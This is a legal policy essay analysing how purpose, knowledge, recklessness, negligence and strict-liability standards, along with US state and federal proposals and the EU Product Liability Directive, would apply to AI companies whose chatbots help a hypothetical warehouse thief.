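A duty to act on notice invites false notices. A man could report his former wife as a dangerous user, and the company might close her account because that was cheaper than investigating. The duty could instead be to have a person read the conversation promptly, with no duty to close the account unless the conversation supported the complaint. This would deal with most malicious notices, though it would somewhat reduce the privacy of the people they name. It would not solve the more basic problem that a company can avoid knowledge by not reading anything.

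### Florida's proposed penalties

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, called on 8 September 2026 for criminal penalties against companies whose AI systems participate in crimes. He said such a company "is not a bystander", according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The proposal would cover businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system, including those with practical control over its training or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. A company might also have to suspend business in the state, according to Perry's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

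Uthmeier's office did not publish the text of a bill or specify what a company must have known or intended. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that legislators will not consider the proposal before their March session unless someone calls a special one.

So nobody can say yet how Florida's law would decide the warehouse case. If "participates" means only that the chatbot's answers helped, the company could be guilty even if nobody there had heard of the thief, which would be harsher than any accomplice rule described so far. If prosecutors had to prove that someone at the company consciously disregarded a substantial risk, the company would probably be guilty only if an employee had read the announcement, or if managers had ignored repeated warnings that the chatbot was helping people who announced crimes. Uthmeier's questions about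 executives ("How aware were they of the behaviors of the crimes that took place?") suggest that he thinks awareness matters, at least in deciding whether individuals are to blame.

Prosecutors have been cautious about alleging recklessness in similar cases. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, they found "no basis for criminal liability" against the company and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service. According to Just Security's guide, an AI developer might itself face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific, serious harm and refused to adopt feasible safeguards widely recognised in the industry.

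Laura Sheppard, a defence lawyer, goes further in the Daily Journal and proposes prosecuting "the functional equivalent" of a guilty mind. If a chatbot helps with a crime despite having information that would make the crime obvious to a person, the law would treat this as equivalent to a person's knowledge. Prosecutors would not have to find an employee who knew, and the company would be liable when the thief announces his plan. But Sheppard does not say whom the law would punish, or how. It might be sensible to fine a company for what its software inferred, but not to imprison an engineer for it.

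Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want the developers and operators of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to face criminal and civil liability when those agents are involved in hacking. They have introduced a bill, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill concerns attacks by agents, so it would not help a warehouse owner if the thief only asked an AI questions and did the stealing himself.

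### The Illinois bill that limits liability

Under Illinois's proposed Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the developer of a very large model "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A person who suffered such a harm could no longer win against a developer that had published both documents by proving only ordinary carelessness.

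A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it. The warehouse theft is far too small to qualify, and a human committed it, so the bill would not affect the owner's lawsuit.

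The bill would matter if the four questions had concerned a pathogen and the user had killed 200 people. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the families could not recover for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer caused the deaths intentionally or recklessly, for instance by releasing the model after its own tests had shown that the model could guide a novice through the work.

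The measure is an OpenAI initiative, according to Cutinello, who covered the committee hearing for The Daily Line. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that critics consider it unusually permissive. The bill has stalled, and after several extended deadlines the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

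It seems perverse to protect a developer from negligence suits only when the harm is enormous. Supporters can answer that damages that large could bankrupt a company over one honest mistake. They can also argue that the shield would reward developers for publishing their safety plans, but this reason is weak because a legislature can simply require the plans. Schweikert of Capitol News Illinois reports that the state's lawmakers passed a different transparency bill, SB 315, modelled on laws in New York and California, and sent it to the governor after a unanimous House vote.

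### Negligence and defective products

In a negligence suit, the warehouse owner would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his loss. He would not need to show that any employee knew about the thief. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that negligence law already applies to AI developers, although courts have barely begun to work out how.

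The thief's own choice to steal is an obstacle to holding the developer liable, because courts tend to excuse a careless defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies openly warn about misuse of their models, which makes it hard for them to call it unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that "foreseeability" is pliable and that some courts have protected gun makers even from claims about foreseeable misuse, and they expect different states to reach different answers.

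The AI LEAD Act, a bill Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council and would let a plaintiff base a claim on the availability of a reasonable alternative design.

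The owner would therefore have to describe a better chatbot. He might propose one that rereads the whole conversation before each answer and stops discussing guards once the earlier questions point to a theft. His claim would be strong if the company's chatbot had told the thief when nobody would be watching the loading bay, but weak if it had given only the four ordinary answers, because his proposed design would also refuse job applicants and small business owners. A failure-to-warn claim makes little sense here because the thief already knew that theft was harmful, and the owner was not a user who would have seen a warning.

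Other drafts take a similar approach. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. In September, Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also discussing a law that would make companies responsible for designing safe products. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) says it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. The warehouse owner is a third party, but a chatbot that only answers questions may not count as an agent causing harm.

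The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a court will often ask much the same questions as in an American design-defect case.

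The warehouse owner could not recover for its stock under the Directive, which excludes property used only for professional purposes and does not allow companies to claim. A guard injured by the thief might have a claim, and the thief's part in the injury would not reduce the AI company's liability. Under the Directive's preamble, however, information is not a product. The company would argue that its chatbot worked properly and only supplied information, as a newspaper does. The guard's lawyer would reply that the defect was in the software that selected the information.

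Jurors in a negligence case might also judge the company with too much hindsight. They would see four questions followed by a theft, but not the thousand honest people who had asked the same things. Expert witnesses can tell them how common such questions are. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that many of the leading experts have close ties to the companies, but the standard can be kept if more independent experts are found.

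### Liability without fault

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then have to pay for the harm it causes however careful they were, as people who store explosives in a town or keep wild animals already do. Weil is concerned mainly with catastrophes. A company that had killed everyone could not pay damages, so he would add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster and require developers to buy insurance.

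A warehouse theft is not the kind of harm that makes advanced AI abnormally dangerous, so the owner might well lose even under Weil's rule. Even if a legislature went further and made companies liable for every crime their chatbots helped to cause, the owner would still have to prove that the answers made a difference. The facts about alarms and vans probably did not if the thief could have found them in ten minutes with a search engine, but the advice about the loading bay might have. The need to prove causation would therefore protect some of the ordinary help that German courts protect through the doctrine of neutral contributions.

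Strict liability for thefts might also cost the company little per user. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot has ten million users, a hundred of them plan warehouse thefts, and each theft causes a loss of $55,000. If the chatbot caused all hundred thefts, the company would owe $5.5 million, or 55 cents per user. If it caused only one, the company would owe about half a cent per user. The company could add this to the subscription price and keep answering questions.

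When a single user could kill thousands, however, damages might exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of paying them would not deter it enough. Compulsory insurance could help, as it does for American nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a cap and may find such risks impossible to price.

They also raise the opposite problem, that strict liability could make an AI company withdraw a service that does more good than harm. The company would pay for the harm its product does but collect only part of the benefit, since much of the value of a good answer goes to the user and other people. Limiting strict liability to a few exceptional dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would reduce this risk but would leave most victims of AI-assisted crime to rely on negligence claims.

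### Rewarding the company that does not look

The choice of standard also affects how a company behaves before any theft. Suppose two AI companies each have 1,100 users who ask all four of the thief's questions, and 100 of these users at each company are thieves. (These figures are also invented.) The first company has its staff read the full conversations. They recognise 90 of the thieves and close their accounts, but wrongly clear the other ten. The second company doesn't read any of the conversations.

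Under a knowledge test, the first company could be liable in ten cases. In each one, an employee read a conversation before the theft, and the warehouse owner can argue that the employee understood it. The second company helped all 100 thieves but would not be liable, because nobody there knew about any of them. Something similar has already happened in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, where the plaintiffs' best evidence exists because OpenAI had people review the shooter's account.

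Under the knowledge test, looking for misuse does not in itself make a company liable, and a company that recognises a thief and cuts him off is not liable either. But looking costs money and creates records that may be embarrassing later, and the company gets no legal benefit from it.

Negligence reduces this problem but does not remove it. The second company could be liable for failing to look, but Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies might avoid investigating or documenting their models' risks, because plaintiffs could use the documents to prove that the companies were careless.

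Negligence also gives the company a reason to refuse too often. Suppose that refusing the fourth answer to all 1,100 users would prevent one theft and save $55,000, and that the answer is worth $80 to each of the thousand honest users. Refusing would cost those users $80,000, more than it saves, so a perfectly informed jury would not find the company negligent for answering. But the company itself may lose only $5 for each user it refuses, or $5,500 in all. If it sees even a one in five chance that a jury will get the case wrong and award $55,000, its expected liability for answering is $11,000, which is more than it would lose by refusing, so it will refuse.

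The same reasoning applies to surveillance. A company that fears negligence suits might demand identity documents, link accounts and keep conversations for years, and most of the privacy lost would be that of honest users. These measures might not work very well against a careful thief, who can take each question to a different company.

### Three possible repairs

**Wilful blindness.** The *Global-Tech* test would not catch the second company, because nobody there believed that any particular user was probably a thief. A legislature could broaden the doctrine to treat a company as knowing what it would have learned from its own warnings. This would catch a company whose filter produced reliable alerts that nobody opened. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) suggests that automation need not excuse a company if the relevant knowledge existed "at the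 design or policy level". The paper mentions a New Mexico jury that found Meta civilly liable on evidence that it knew of specific harms to children and kept the design choices that contributed to them.

But a company with no filter has no alerts to ignore, so if the law punished only companies that ignored alerts, some would decide not to build a filter.

**Safe harbours.** The law could protect a company that monitors its service in good faith. In the case of the ten thieves whom the first company wrongly cleared, the law could provide that a reviewer's honest mistake does not count as knowledge. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or treat doing so as evidence that they were careful. They are more cautious about complete immunity for companies that meet a fixed set of requirements, because those companies would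 have little reason to do more, and safety practices might stop improving.

Under SB 3444, a developer's protocol must describe how it will monitor for critical harm if it runs the model itself. But the developer keeps its immunity if it adhered to the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, this condition would be met by a company that promised to monitor its users, released the model and then stopped monitoring, though a court might find that reckless. A safe harbour meant to discourage companies from failing to monitor would have to depend on what they do after release, and it should not protect a company whose reviewer recognised the plan and let it continue.

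**Reporting duties.** Uthmeier told reporters that the Florida State gunman's questions should at least have led to an alert, so that the police could assess the threat themselves. OpenAI has said it tries to balance safety against "privacy and other civil liberties".

The effect of a duty to report depends largely on its threshold. If companies had to report everyone who asked all four of the warehouse questions, the police would receive the names of 1,100 people, 1,000 of them innocent. If companies had to report only users who had also announced a robbery, nearly all the reports would be correct on the same invented figures, but the police would hear about far fewer thieves. A duty limited to imminent threats to life would exclude the warehouse case, which is probably right for a property crime.

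A reporting duty that begins only when an employee knows about a threat again favours companies that don't read their users' conversations. To fix that, the law would also have to require some monitoring. Ramsden and Loring note that courts have historically been wary of duties that would require pervasive monitoring. If the government compelled a company to search private conversations for evidence of crime, a court might also treat the company as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

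The proposed changes work better together than separately. A narrow duty to check for grave threats within a single conversation would give the second company a reason to start checking, and protection for honest mistakes would remove most of the first company's reason to stop. Neither change would justify linking every account that one person might own.

### Models that anyone can download

If the thief downloads a model and runs it on his own computer, the developer does not see his questions and cannot refuse the fourth answer, close an account or call the police. A duty based on knowledge of a particular user would almost never apply. Wilful blindness would not establish that knowledge, because a developer who publishes a model is not avoiding the truth about someone it already suspects.

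A knowledge test therefore gives a developer some reason to publish its model's weights instead of running a service. SB 3444 would strengthen that reason. It requires a description of monitoring only "to the extent that the frontier model is deployed by the developer", so a publisher of weights could qualify for the shield without a monitoring plan.

Negligence can still apply, but a court would have to judge the decision to release the model, not the answers it later gave. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or adding reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal then uses the system to write a destructive computer worm that he could not otherwise have made. The company might well be liable. But a company would not be liable for releasing a model that can explain van hire, because no sensible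 tester would have treated that ability as a danger before release.

Other people can also alter a downloaded model. A rival Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, would make a deployer liable as a developer if it makes a "material and substantial change" to the product. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer likewise includes anyone who substantially modifies a covered product. If a hobbyist removed a model's safeguards and posted the new version, and the thief used that version, the hobbyist would be the more natural defendant but may have no money. The original developer should also have expected someone to remove the safeguards if doing so takes an afternoon.

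Strict liability would reach the publisher most directly, but courts typically decline to impose it on a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. A statute could override that rule, but the publisher of a free model would then owe damages for uses it could not see or refuse, with no subscription income to cover them. Many publishers would stop releasing models. That might be the right result for a model that could help start an epidemic, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. For ordinary models, it would sacrifice much research and cheap software to prevent a few crimes, most of which the criminals could have committed anyway. The EU's Directive avoids part of the problem by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

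Florida's proposal mentions companies that "distribute" an AI system, so it could cover publishers as well as providers. Whether it should depends largely on which mental state it requires for liability, which its drafters have not yet specified.

### Four versions of the warehouse case

The table assumes that the thief used a general-purpose chatbot run by its provider, that he received only ordinary answers, and that the theft took place. "Many accounts" means he asked each question from a different account with the same company. The recklessness row describes a possible law, since Florida has not published its own, and the last row describes a rule broader than Weil's. If the thief had used a downloaded model instead, the company would not be liable under the first four rules in any version, and probably not under negligence either.

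| Standard | One question | Four questions in one conversation | Four questions from many accounts | Four questions and a stated intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable unless someone at the company wanted the theft |
| Ban on purpose-built tools | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable, because the chatbot has many lawful uses |
| Knowledge of the user's plan | Not liable | Not liable, even if an employee read the conversation | Not liable | Liable if an employee read the statement and let the chatbot continue |
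| Recklessness | Not liable | Probably not liable for a theft; possibly liable if an employee saw signs of a bombing | Not liable | Liable if an employee ignored the statement, and perhaps if managers ignored repeated failures of this kind |
| Negligence or defective design | Not liable | Probably not liable, because refusing would also affect many honest users | Almost certainly not liable, because linking accounts is costly and intrusive | Probably liable if a simple safeguard would have stopped the help and prevented the theft |
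| Strict liability for any crime the chatbot helps to cause | Liable only if the answer made a difference, which is unlikely | Liable if the answers together made a difference | Same as for one conversation | Same as for one conversation; the statement affects fault, not causation |
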